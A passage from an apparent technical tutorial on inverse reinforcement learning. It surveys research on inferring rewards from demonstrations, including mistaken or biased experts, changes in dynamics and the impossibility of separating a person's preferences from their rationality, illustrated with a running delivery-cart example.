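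The problem is like fixing a ship's position from two compass bearings. If the bearings cross at a wide angle, a small error in either moves the estimated position only slightly. If they are nearly parallel, the same error can move it by miles. Each environment has a set of reward changes that it cannot reveal, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angle θ between the two sets after excluding constants, which no environment reveals. Suppose both experts fall short of optimal under the learned reward by at most ε̂. The loss from using that reward under any other dynamics is then at most

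ε̂ ÷ (c × sin²(θ/2))

where c depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60° to 6° makes this bound about 90 times as large.

They tested this on a grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward then did better in two new grids, one with a south wind and one with no wind but swapped controls.

The bound is very loose because c can be tiny. For the usual entropy bonus, 1/c includes the factor exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 485 million. The factor grows as the expert becomes less random.

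Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a guarantee for a learner with only one expert. If the new dynamics are close enough to the old, the loss is at most a constant times the larger of two quantities: the error in fitting the expert, and a term that grows with the square of the sine of the largest angle between the two environments' sets. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result, which allows the reward to depend on the next state and to be arbitrarily large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow neither, so the leftover from shaping stays small when the change in dynamics is small. This kind of guarantee doesn't cover Route D, because removing the fence completely changes the result of an action.

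### Letting the learner choose the dynamics

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Victor Villin and colleagues present a method that actively chooses environments and has guarantees for finite data. It is meant for settings where environments are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect, such as a robotics laboratory that can easily adjust an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In each round, the learner picks one of the available environments and observes the expert acting in it. The goal is to find a reward that minimizes the worst loss across all the available environments.

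The guarantees require strong assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, with a known limit on the size of the weights. The expert must be optimal apart from the entropy bonus, and the learner must know the temperature. An error in the temperature adds a term to the bounds.

The method measures how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would change if the weights changed slightly. For a single choice between routes at a temperature of 1, this information about w equals the variance of the metres of lawn that the courier crosses. With w = 1, the university could learn more from each trip by closing B:

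| Open routes | Information about w per trip |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A, B and C | 2.2 |
| A, B, C and D | 3.5 |
| A and C | 6.7 |

If w were 0.9 instead of 1, a courier choosing only between A and C would take C on 23 per cent of trips instead of 12 per cent. A courier choosing only between A and B would take A on 23 per cent of trips instead of 27 per cent, a difference that takes many more trips to detect.

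These figures depend on the true w, which the learner doesn't know at the start, so the method has two phases. In the warm-up, the learner takes each environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is good enough to judge which environments are informative. In the active phase, it picks the environment that would add the most information in directions where it has gathered little so far. After each choice, the learner has less to gain from visiting similar environments.

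Villin and colleagues prove that if the warm-up takes at most half of the n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the number of independent directions in the weights that the environments can reveal, but not with the number of environments. If the learner kept taking every environment in turn, the number of environments would replace the number of directions in the bound. With 100 environments and 10 directions, the active method's bound is 10 times lower. The length of the warm-up still depends on the number of environments.

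For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term that only a better set of environments can reduce, however much data the learner has. This term reflects parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones. If none of the available campuses has a gravel path, the learner can't learn how the courier values gravel, and it may send the cart the wrong way on a campus that has one.

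Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts. In one experiment, the learner had 10 random environments with 20 states each and saw 100 demonstrations. They then measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments the learner had never seen. The sets of environments were either evenly varied, meaning all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, or unevenly varied, meaning only some were alike.

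| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly varied sets | Worst loss × 100, unevenly varied sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Two phases | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse in new ones than a cloned policy, so learning a reward was an advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Choosing the environments actively made little difference in the evenly varied sets, where every environment added something. In the unevenly varied sets, it cut the worst loss by about a third compared with using each environment in turn.

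The largest saving came in a second experiment with 100 mazes, in which the expert tried to reach one of three goals and wait there. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did after 100. The proof doesn't cover this version, but it does cover the two-phase method, which caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary. They could not calculate its required length, which depends on the unknown reward, and set it to a third of the demonstrations.

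The active learner often picked mazes that had no solution. When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is worth more than another. A person in such a maze might instead search for a way through or give up near the entrance. A learner that assumes random wandering would then wrongly infer that the person prefers certain squares.

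## What if the expert makes random mistakes?

A learner can infer the whole ranking of policies from an expert's random mistakes, but only if the mistakes follow the pattern the learner assumes. Learners usually assume Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action falls exponentially as the action gets worse.

### The Boltzmann formula

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes action a with probability

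P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) ÷ (sum of exp(βQ(s, b)) over all actions b)

The number β (beta) is the inverse of the temperature. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert comes closer to always choosing the best action. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in Q, because adding the same amount to every Q multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

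With w = 1, the cart's three routes cost 10, 9 and 12. If β = 1, the courier's probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to exp(−10), exp(−9) and exp(−12), or about 26, 71 and 4 per cent. These add up to 101 because of rounding.

The learner can run this calculation backwards. The ratio of two probabilities no longer contains the sum they share, and its logarithm is β times the difference in cost:

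log(P(B) ÷ P(A)) = β(3 − 2w) = 1

log(P(B) ÷ P(C)) = β(6w − 3) = 3

Adding three times the first equation to the second gives 6β = 6, so β = 1. The first equation then gives w = 1. The learner can separate β from the costs only because we fixed the cost of a minute at 1. If we hadn't fixed it, we could double the costs of minutes and lawn, halve β, and get the same probabilities.

These equations require the exact probabilities, and those of rare mistakes are hard to estimate. The courier has a 34 per cent chance of never taking C in a 30-day month. The second ratio is then infinite, so the best-fitting β grows without limit and w tends to 1.5, the top of the range for a courier who never errs. As with the courier who always takes B, a penalty on large values prevents this.

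### Maximum entropy

We can also derive the formula without assuming anything about mistakes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from feature matching and points out that many behaviours can have the same average features. For example, three trips along C take 12 minutes and cross 24 metres of lawn. So do one trip along A and two along D, the route that opened when the fence came down.

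Of the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, they choose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and equals the sum of −p log p over all trajectories, where p is the probability of each trajectory. Choosing the most even distribution adds as little as possible to what the demonstrations show.

Finding it is a constrained maximisation, so we introduce a multiplier wₖ for each feature. Let f(ξ) list the feature totals of a trajectory ξ. When we set the derivative with respect to p(ξ) to zero, we get

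log p(ξ) = −w · f(ξ) + constant

The probability of a trajectory is therefore proportional to exp(−w · f(ξ)). This is the Boltzmann formula again, with the multipliers w as the penalty weights on the features and β absorbed into them.

To find the multipliers, an algorithm starts with a guess and compares the model's average features with the expert's. If the model crosses more lawn than the courier did, the algorithm raises the penalty for crossing lawn, and repeats until the averages match. The resulting weights also maximize the probability of the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer explain that framing the problem as maximizing this probability allows a neural network to replace the weighted sum of features. The feature-matching argument no longer applies then, but they report that the method still seems to work well.

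Because the features match, the learner earns nearly the same true reward as the expert, as it does with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Ziebart and colleagues found their method more robust to noise than one that looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is clearly better than every alternative, since noisy behaviour may not be clearly better than any of them. They applied their method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with features such as road type and number of lanes. The model recommended routes that used some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic.

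### When outcomes are uncertain

Maximum entropy over whole trajectories goes wrong when actions have random outcomes, because it counts the environment's randomness as well as the expert's. Suppose the cart can leave a building by a plain door or by a revolving door that lets it out on the left or the right at random, and the courier doesn't care how it leaves. The revolving door leads to two trajectories and the plain door to one, so the method predicts that the courier will use the revolving door two thirds of the time. If the courier uses both doors equally often, the learner wrongly infers that the courier dislikes the revolving door.

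Maximum causal entropy counts only the randomness in the expert's choices, given what the expert knows at the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that this stops the learner from seeking unpredictable situations for their own sake. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle to games with very many players.

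The resulting policy satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(S′)]

V(s) = (1/β) × log(sum of exp(βQ(s, a)) over all actions a)

P(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

These equations resemble those for an optimal policy, except that V is a "soft" maximum, which is higher when there are more good options. This distinguishes the model from Boltzmann rationality. Suppose one road leads straight to the door for a total reward of −9, and another leads to a junction with three exits, each of which gives a total reward of −9.5. With β = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational courier takes the road to the junction 38 per cent of the time. A maximum-causal-entropy courier takes it 65 per cent of the time, because the three exits raise its value from −9.5 to −9.5 + log 3 = −8.4. A learner that observed the maximum-causal-entropy courier but assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the road to the junction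 was 0.6 better, when it is 0.5 worse.

### What a wrong temperature does

Nobody knows a person's β in advance. For a single expert, a wrong guess just rescales the inferred reward, because behaviour depends only on β times the reward. If the learner assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, it infers a reward half as large as the true one, which ranks all policies in the same order. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that both models recover the correct ranking when β is wrong, and that no other error in either model always leaves the ranking intact.

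The result holds only if the learner can rescale the reward. Suppose the learner fixes the penalty for a minute at 1, as we did, assumes β = 0.2 and estimates only w, the penalty for lawn, from the courier's choices. A courier that random should cross the lawn more often than this one does, and the learner can explain the difference only by raising w. The best fit is w = 1.69, which makes A the best route. Any assumed β below about 0.25 leads to the same mistake. If the learner could also change the penalty for a minute, it would set both penalties to 5 and correctly choose B.

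An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a wrong temperature adds a loss that grows with the square of the relative error and doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's, though the two seem to conflict, because they measure different things. In the appendix, the machine follows the same entropy-seeking model as the expert, and its score includes the bonus for randomness. Rescaling the reward changes how random the machine is, which changes this score.

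The table shows what happens when the learner assumes β = 1 and the machine acts on the inferred reward with that same β.

| Courier's actual β | Inferred cost of a minute and of a metre | Machine's use of A, B, C | Average true cost | Loss when the score includes the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33%, 55%, 12% | 9.70 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 26%, 71%, 4% | 9.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 12%, 88%, 0.2% | 9.13 | 0.09 |

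In the last row, the machine has the lowest true cost but still loses 0.09, because it is less random than is optimal under the score. Small errors in β lead to small losses, 0.002 if the courier's β is 1.1 and 0.007 if it is 1.2. A machine that always takes the best route under the inferred reward takes B in all three cases and loses nothing.

### Demonstrators of different skill

A wrong temperature does more damage when demonstrations come from several people. Suppose two couriers both think that crossing a metre of lawn is as bad as crossing a metre of flower bed, with a penalty of 1 for each. The first, with β = 2, chooses between two routes that differ only in that one crosses a metre of lawn, and avoids the lawn 88 per cent of the time. The second, with β = 0.5, faces the same choice on another campus with a metre of flower bed, and avoids it 62 per cent of the time. A learner that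 assumes the same β for both infers that crossing lawn is four times as bad as crossing flowers. On a third campus, it would send the cart across two metres of flowers to spare one metre of lawn, although the true penalty for that route is twice as large.

Giving each courier a separate β doesn't help here, because the second courier's choices could come from carelessness or from caring less about flowers. To tell these apart, the learner must see both couriers make choices that involve the same feature. Some methods estimate each demonstrator's expertise. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), for example, gives each demonstrator an unknown skill level between 0 and 1. It assumes demonstrators differ only in how they mix the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, which would not be true of people who are good at different things.

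Mistakes are a bigger problem when they are so common that they look like preferences. Say one courier takes B on 90 per cent of days and A on the rest, while two others always take A because they don't know about B. A accounts for 70 per cent of all trips, so a learner that assumes β = 1 concludes that A is better than B by log(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85 minutes. Skalse and Abate prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner using the Boltzmann model is sure to find the optimal policy only if the best action in each state is also the most frequent. The two couriers' mistakes are also biased rather than random, like those of the short-sighted people in *Human irrationality* (2021).

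One remedy is to assign a lower β to demonstrators known to be unreliable, so that their choices count for less. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove that this isn't enough. Their example has two actions whose rewards add up to 1. A good demonstrator nearly always picks the better action, and the bad ones always pick the worse. If the good demonstrator has β = 5 and the bad ones have β = 0.5, then by their formula 22 bad demonstrators are enough to make the learned reward favour the worse action by at least 0.5.

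### Learning from rankings

An older approach learns a reward from demonstrations ranked by quality. T-REX, from 2019, applies the Boltzmann formula to the comparisons, so the higher a trajectory's total reward, the more likely it is to be ranked above another. The learner can then do better than anyone it has observed. For example, if the only ranking is that a trip along A was better than one along C, the learner can infer that w is above 0.75. If w is also below 1.5, the best route is B, which nobody demonstrated. D-REX, from 2020, produces the rankings automatically. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing noise to the clone's actions and assumes that more noise makes the behaviour worse.

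Kim and colleagues show that this approach can also fail badly, even when all the rankings are correct. In their example, the first of three actions has a true reward of 1 and the other two have a true reward of 0. A good demonstrator always takes the first action, two mediocre ones mostly take the second, and a bad one always takes the third. The rankings place the first three demonstrators above the bad one, but don't rank the good one against the mediocre ones. Two of the three comparisons favour the second action, so T-REX gives it all the reward. Comparing T-REX with the method that Kim and colleagues propose is somewhat unfair here, because their method also receives the information that the good demonstrator is optimal.

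### One bound for each demonstrator

Kim and colleagues' method uses a declared upper limit ε on each demonstrator's regret instead of a model of mistakes. A reward is feasible if no demonstrator's regret under it exceeds the declared limit. Adding another demonstrator can therefore only remove rewards from the feasible set, so it doesn't matter how often a mistake occurs across the group.

Suppose one courier always takes A and another always takes C, and the learner knows that their regrets are at most 1 and 3 minutes. These are their exact regrets when w = 1. The limits give

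A against B: 10 − (7 + 2w) ≤ 1, so w ≥ 1

C against B: (4 + 8w) − (7 + 2w) ≤ 3, so w ≤ 1

The only feasible value is w = 1, so the learner finds the true reward and the best route, B, even though neither courier ever takes B. With looser limits of 1.5 and 4 minutes, w can be anywhere between 0.75 and 1.17, and B is still the best route for every value in that range.

Kim and colleagues cite work by Poiani and colleagues, who showed that suboptimal demonstrators can reduce ambiguity when an optimal one is also available. If a courier who never errs always takes B, w must be between 0.5 and 1.5. Adding the courier who takes A, with a limit of 1.5 minutes, raises the lower end to 0.75. This settles which of A and C is better, except at 0.75, where they tie.

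### When the feasible set is accurate enough

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about when this works without an optimal demonstrator. They scale rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, and scale occupancies to sum to 1 too. They measure the error of the feasible set as the largest regret the truly optimal policy would have under any reward in the set.

The first theorem covers groups whose combined behaviour is close to optimal. For any mixture of the demonstrators,

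error ≤ (distance from the mixture's occupancy to the optimal one) + (average declared limit)

Under any feasible reward, the mixture's regret is at most the average of the limits. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies. Since no single reward exceeds 1, moving from the mixture to the optimal policy changes the total reward by at most this distance.

The second theorem applies even if no demonstrator, or mixture of demonstrators, is close to optimal. Suppose the truly optimal policy has a regret above δ under some reward R̃. Ruling out R̃ requires another reward R′ under which this policy is optimal, and a demonstrator whose regret under R′ is within δ of the declared limit. The optimal policy's advantage over that demonstrator must also be larger under R̃ than under R′. If such a pair exists for every such R̃, the error is at most δ.

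For example, let R̃ be the reward with w = 0.4, which makes C the best route and gives B a regret of 0.6. Let R′ be the reward with w = 1, under which the courier who takes A has a regret of 1, the declared limit. B's advantage over A is 1 under R′ and 2.2 under R̃, an increase of 1.2. The courier's regret under R̃ is B's regret under R̃, plus this increase, plus the courier's regret under R′, which is 0.6 + 1.2 + 1 = 2.8. This is above the limit, so w = 0.4 is not feasible.

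Even when the error is zero, the feasible set contains useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. To pick a single reward, Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a policy known to be much worse, such as choosing actions at random.

### Limits that are too tight

Both theorems assume that the declared limits don't exclude any of the rewards the learner is trying to recover. Kim and colleagues call this dataset consistency. If a limit is too low, the true reward may be infeasible, and adding more demonstrators cannot make it feasible.

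Sometimes the learner can detect the problem. If the declared limits for the couriers on A and C are 1 and 2 minutes, w must be at least 1 and at most 0.83, which is impossible. But with limits of 1.5 and 2 minutes, w can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.83, a range that looks reasonable but doesn't contain the true value. If someone wrongly declares that the courier on A is optimal and gives the courier on C a generous limit of 8 minutes, w lies between 1.5 and 1.75. The learner then sends the cart along A, at a cost of 10 instead of 9.

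Very loose limits avoid this problem but reveal little about the reward, and the second theorem requires the demonstrators' regret to be close to the declared limit. To set the limits well, someone must therefore know roughly how much reward each person loses without knowing the reward itself. Kim and colleagues recognise that these limits may be unavailable in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs on validation data. This check requires an independent measure of good performance.

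### Tests on mazes and a language model

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that could carry the agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use some of the portals and otherwise took the best route square by square. In the first case, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the second case, each demonstrator knew one portal, different from the others'. The declared limit was 0.1 for every demonstrator. The table gives the average regret, over 20 random maps, of the policy that is optimal under the learned reward.

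| Demonstrators | Method | Regret with 1 demonstrator | Regret with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case matters more because none of the demonstrators was close to optimal. Maximum entropy learned almost nothing from the extra demonstrators, since 19 out of 20 walked past any given portal. However, a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, so the figures show that the best policy scores well under the learned reward, but not that a machine maximising this reward would find that policy.

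The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". The five demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often the learned reward scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. A reward that gave every solution the same score would get 50 per cent on this measure.

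Maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent. The feasible-set method reached 64 per cent with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. Part of this advantage may come from the much worse policy that the feasible-set method uses for comparison. That policy wrote "unknown" for every tool, which gave the method direct evidence, unavailable to maximum entropy, that "unknown" was a bad answer. Even with five demonstrators, the learned reward failed to score the correct solution higher in a quarter of the comparisons. Kim and colleagues did not train a model to maximise this reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether optimisation would exploit those errors.

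## What if the expert's mistakes are systematic?

Suppose the courier is always in a hurry, and that this is a mistake because the courier later wishes the cart had crossed less lawn. The true cost of a route is still minutes + metres (w = 1), but the courier chooses as if it were 2 × minutes + metres, with random mistakes on top (β = 1). Routes A, B and C then seem to cost 20, 16 and 16, so the courier takes B and C equally often and A about one day in 110.

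A learner that assumes only random mistakes can fit this record perfectly. It fixes the penalty for a minute at 1 and infers w = 0.5 and β = 2, because 2 × (minutes + 0.5 × metres) equals 2 × minutes + metres. When the fence comes down, the learner sends the cart along route D, which has an estimated penalty of 7 but a true penalty of 13, for a regret of 4.

More demonstrations don't reveal the error, because the learner already predicts the courier's choices exactly and would do so on any other campus. Watching the courier after the fence comes down wouldn't reveal it either, because the hurried courier would take D on 79 per cent of days, as the learner predicts. Unlike a wrong temperature, the hurry changes how much lawn a minute is worth.

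### Short-sightedness and false beliefs

One well-studied bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives too much weight to rewards that are very close. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for it. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how short-sighted the person is. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. The usual discount factor γ never causes such reversals.

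People differ in whether they foresee giving in to temptation. In one example, the shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A "naive" walker sets out for the café but stops for a doughnut, while a "sophisticated" walker expects to give in and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The naive walk looks irrational whatever the walker prefers, because someone who wanted a doughnut could have gone to another branch closer to the start.

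The learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, short-sightedness and random noise. It infers from the naive walk that either the walker's choices are very noisy or the walker is naive and likes the café somewhat better than doughnuts. It handles false beliefs by assuming that people plan based on what they believe about the world. Someone who takes the longer route past a closed noodle shop may be avoiding doughnuts, or may want noodles and not know that the shop is closed.

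In one test, a walker ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The learner that modelled short-sightedness gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, while a learner that didn't model it inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who judged the same walks, 54 per cent chose the café. This is weak support, because 54 per cent is barely a majority and the walker was imaginary, so there was no true preference to compare with.

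Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example in a 2017 post. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. Finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After Alice has waited six days, a learner that assumes her mistakes are random is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it, the learner's estimate of how much she cares only returns to roughly its starting point, because the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

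### Experts who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. A new courier might settle on B only after trying every route. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can infer from an expert who is still learning. They first assume only that the expert's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero over time.

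The observer can then act well by treating the expert's latest action in each state as the best one. It stays one step behind the expert, so it loses no more than the expert does, apart from one initial guess per state. But learning the whole reward is impossible under the same assumption about the expert. For any method, there is some expert for whom the average error never shrinks to zero. Once the courier has settled on B, for example, further trips don't show whether A is better than C.

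The observer can learn more if the expert makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on estimates that approach the true values. If the observer also knows β and the sum of the rewards, it can recover each reward from how often the expert takes each action. Neither result applies to the hurried courier, who keeps losing about 1.5 minutes per trip no matter how long the job lasts.

### Options the expert never considered

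A learner can also be wrong about which options the expert was choosing between. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger pack infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

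Suppose the fence in the cart example is already down, and a new courier knows only routes C and D. With w = 1, C costs 12 and D costs 13, so the courier takes C to spare the lawn. A learner whose model still has the fence up treats this as a choice of C over A and B. It infers that w is at most 0.5, and so that the lawn hardly matters. Once its model is updated to show the fence down, the learner sends the cart along D.

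Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error in a learner's assumptions about which options a person has. In four small grid worlds, a simulated person chose the best path from a limited set, while the learner assumed a different set. They measured regret against a learner that knew the person's real options, so regret is negative when the error happened to help.

| Options the learner assumed | Did the person's options include the best one? | Mean regret |
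|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and some extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options and some extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and some extra ones | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's options and some extra ones | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. There, as with the courier who took C, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the learner assumed they were choosing from. The learner then infers nearly the opposite of the true reward.

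The regrets in the first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options. The person has one set and the learner assumes the other, with both arrangements equally likely. Swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret, so the average is zero. This symmetry is unlikely in practice, because people overlook options for consistent reasons. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". The best path avoided a lava field and never reached the goal. The learner assumed that the person had rejected this path, and its regret was 0.67.

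Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners assume a large set of options. This avoids the worst case in the table, but it doesn't prevent the mistake with the peanuts, which the robot made because it assumed too many options.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

Demonstrators may also be trying to teach, like the person who shows a robot how to make coffee. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal robot, which assumes that people simply pursue their goals, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that they are trying to teach.

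Suppose a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass, and it observes a person taking the pavement. If the grass is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a person who isn't teaching takes either route with equal probability, while a teacher always walks on the grass. Suppose also that the two possibilities were equally likely at first. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, then assigns a probability of two thirds to the grass being forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, assigns a probability of one, which is far too high if the person wasn't teaching.

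Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming teaching is never better than wrongly assuming its absence. The proof compares four pairs, from best to worst:

1. a teacher with a pedagogic robot
2. a teacher with a literal robot
3. a non-teacher with a literal robot
4. a non-teacher with a pedagogic robot

The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pedagogic robot is by definition a teacher's best partner. The second does at least as well as the third because, by assumption, teaching never makes a literal robot perform worse. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal robot is a non-teacher's best partner.

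Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from 60 people moving through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible rewards. Some participants only earned points for themselves, while others also earned points for how well a later learner did after seeing their path. The literal robot identified the reward more accurately in both groups, although its lead in the teaching group was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers, so the real teachers must have differed from the model. About 30 per cent of them fitted the non-teaching model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, still above the literal robot's. The mixture therefore explains only part of the result with real people.

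### Good predictions, wrong values

It seems natural to fix such problems with a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately. Milli and Dragan show that this can make the inferred reward worse. In their example, there are two possible goals and three possible demonstrations, X, Y and Z:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

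One model matches these frequencies exactly, so it gives Y a probability of one third under either goal. Another model wrongly gives Y a probability of two thirds under goal 2. The data are four times as likely under the accurate model. But suppose a learner starts by assuming that both goals are equally likely, when goal 2 is in fact twice as common as goal 1. Seeing Y doesn't change that assumption if the learner uses the accurate model, but correctly leads it to favour goal 2 if it uses the inaccurate one. The inaccurate model's error makes up for the error in the learner's starting assumption.

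Steinhardt and Evans describe a more worrying case, in which someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A learner that understands the goal but is slightly wrong about how people plan may predict less accurately. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the first learner expects the person to keep doing the boring task instead of taking the shortcut. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of how someone works would reveal the goal. They answer that simple models that ignore an underlying structure have sometimes predicted better than models that include it.

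An inferred reward may be unsafe to act on even if it predicts the expert's behaviour perfectly in every possible situation. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. Assuming that Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour well, but an assistant that acted on this assumption might offer him cigarettes at random moments. People judge such cases from their experience of addiction, which is hard to formalise. One suggestion is to give more weight to choices people make after careful reflection, but Steinhardt and Evans note that how to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm is an open problem.

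### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and irrationality. A learner observes only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

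Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line. Let the planner be a rule that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Without assumptions about the planner, then, behaviour doesn't rule out a single reward. For example, all of the following explain a courier who always takes B:

| Planner | Reward |
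|---|---|
| Take the route with the highest reward | True reward (w = 1) |
| Take B whatever the reward is | Zero for every route |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking B, 0 for anything else |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for taking B, 0 for anything else |
| Take the route with the lowest reward | Negative of the true reward |

The middle three explanations are degenerate because each can be built from the policy alone. The last explanation is the most dangerous. It describes an anti-rational courier who wants to waste time and ruin the lawn but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. A machine that acted on this explanation to help the courier would take the worst route.

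Watching the expert in more environments can reduce other kinds of ambiguity, but it may not help here. This is because an anti-rational planner with the reversed reward behaves exactly like a rational planner with the true reward in every environment.

### Half of the maximal regret

The next result concerns how much a machine risks if it has to act without knowing the reward. An earlier version of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), contains the full proof, which adapts work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. Write J(π) for the total that a policy π earns under a reward R. Under the negative reward −R, the same policy earns −J(π), and the best policy is the one that was worst under R. The two regrets therefore add up to a fixed amount:

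regret under R + regret under −R = (max J − J(π)) + (J(π) − min J) = max J − min J

Any policy's regret must be at least half of this gap under at least one of R and −R. For the reward with the largest gap, the gap is the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. The theorem about planners shows that the person's behaviour can't rule out either R or −R, so every policy risks at least half of that maximum.

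For the cart, the best and worst routes differ in reward by 3. Route A has a regret of 1 under the true reward and 2 under its negative, and route B has regrets of 0 and 3. Tossing a coin between B and C gives an expected regret of 1.5 under both, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

This bound is a worst case over all rewards, including implausible ones. A learner with grounds to assume that the courier doesn't want to ruin the lawn can ignore the second column of regrets and take B, but the courier's behaviour can't provide those grounds.

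### Why simplicity doesn't help

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, doesn't solve the problem. Scientists also face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The idea of an anti-rational courier seems needlessly complicated by comparison. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

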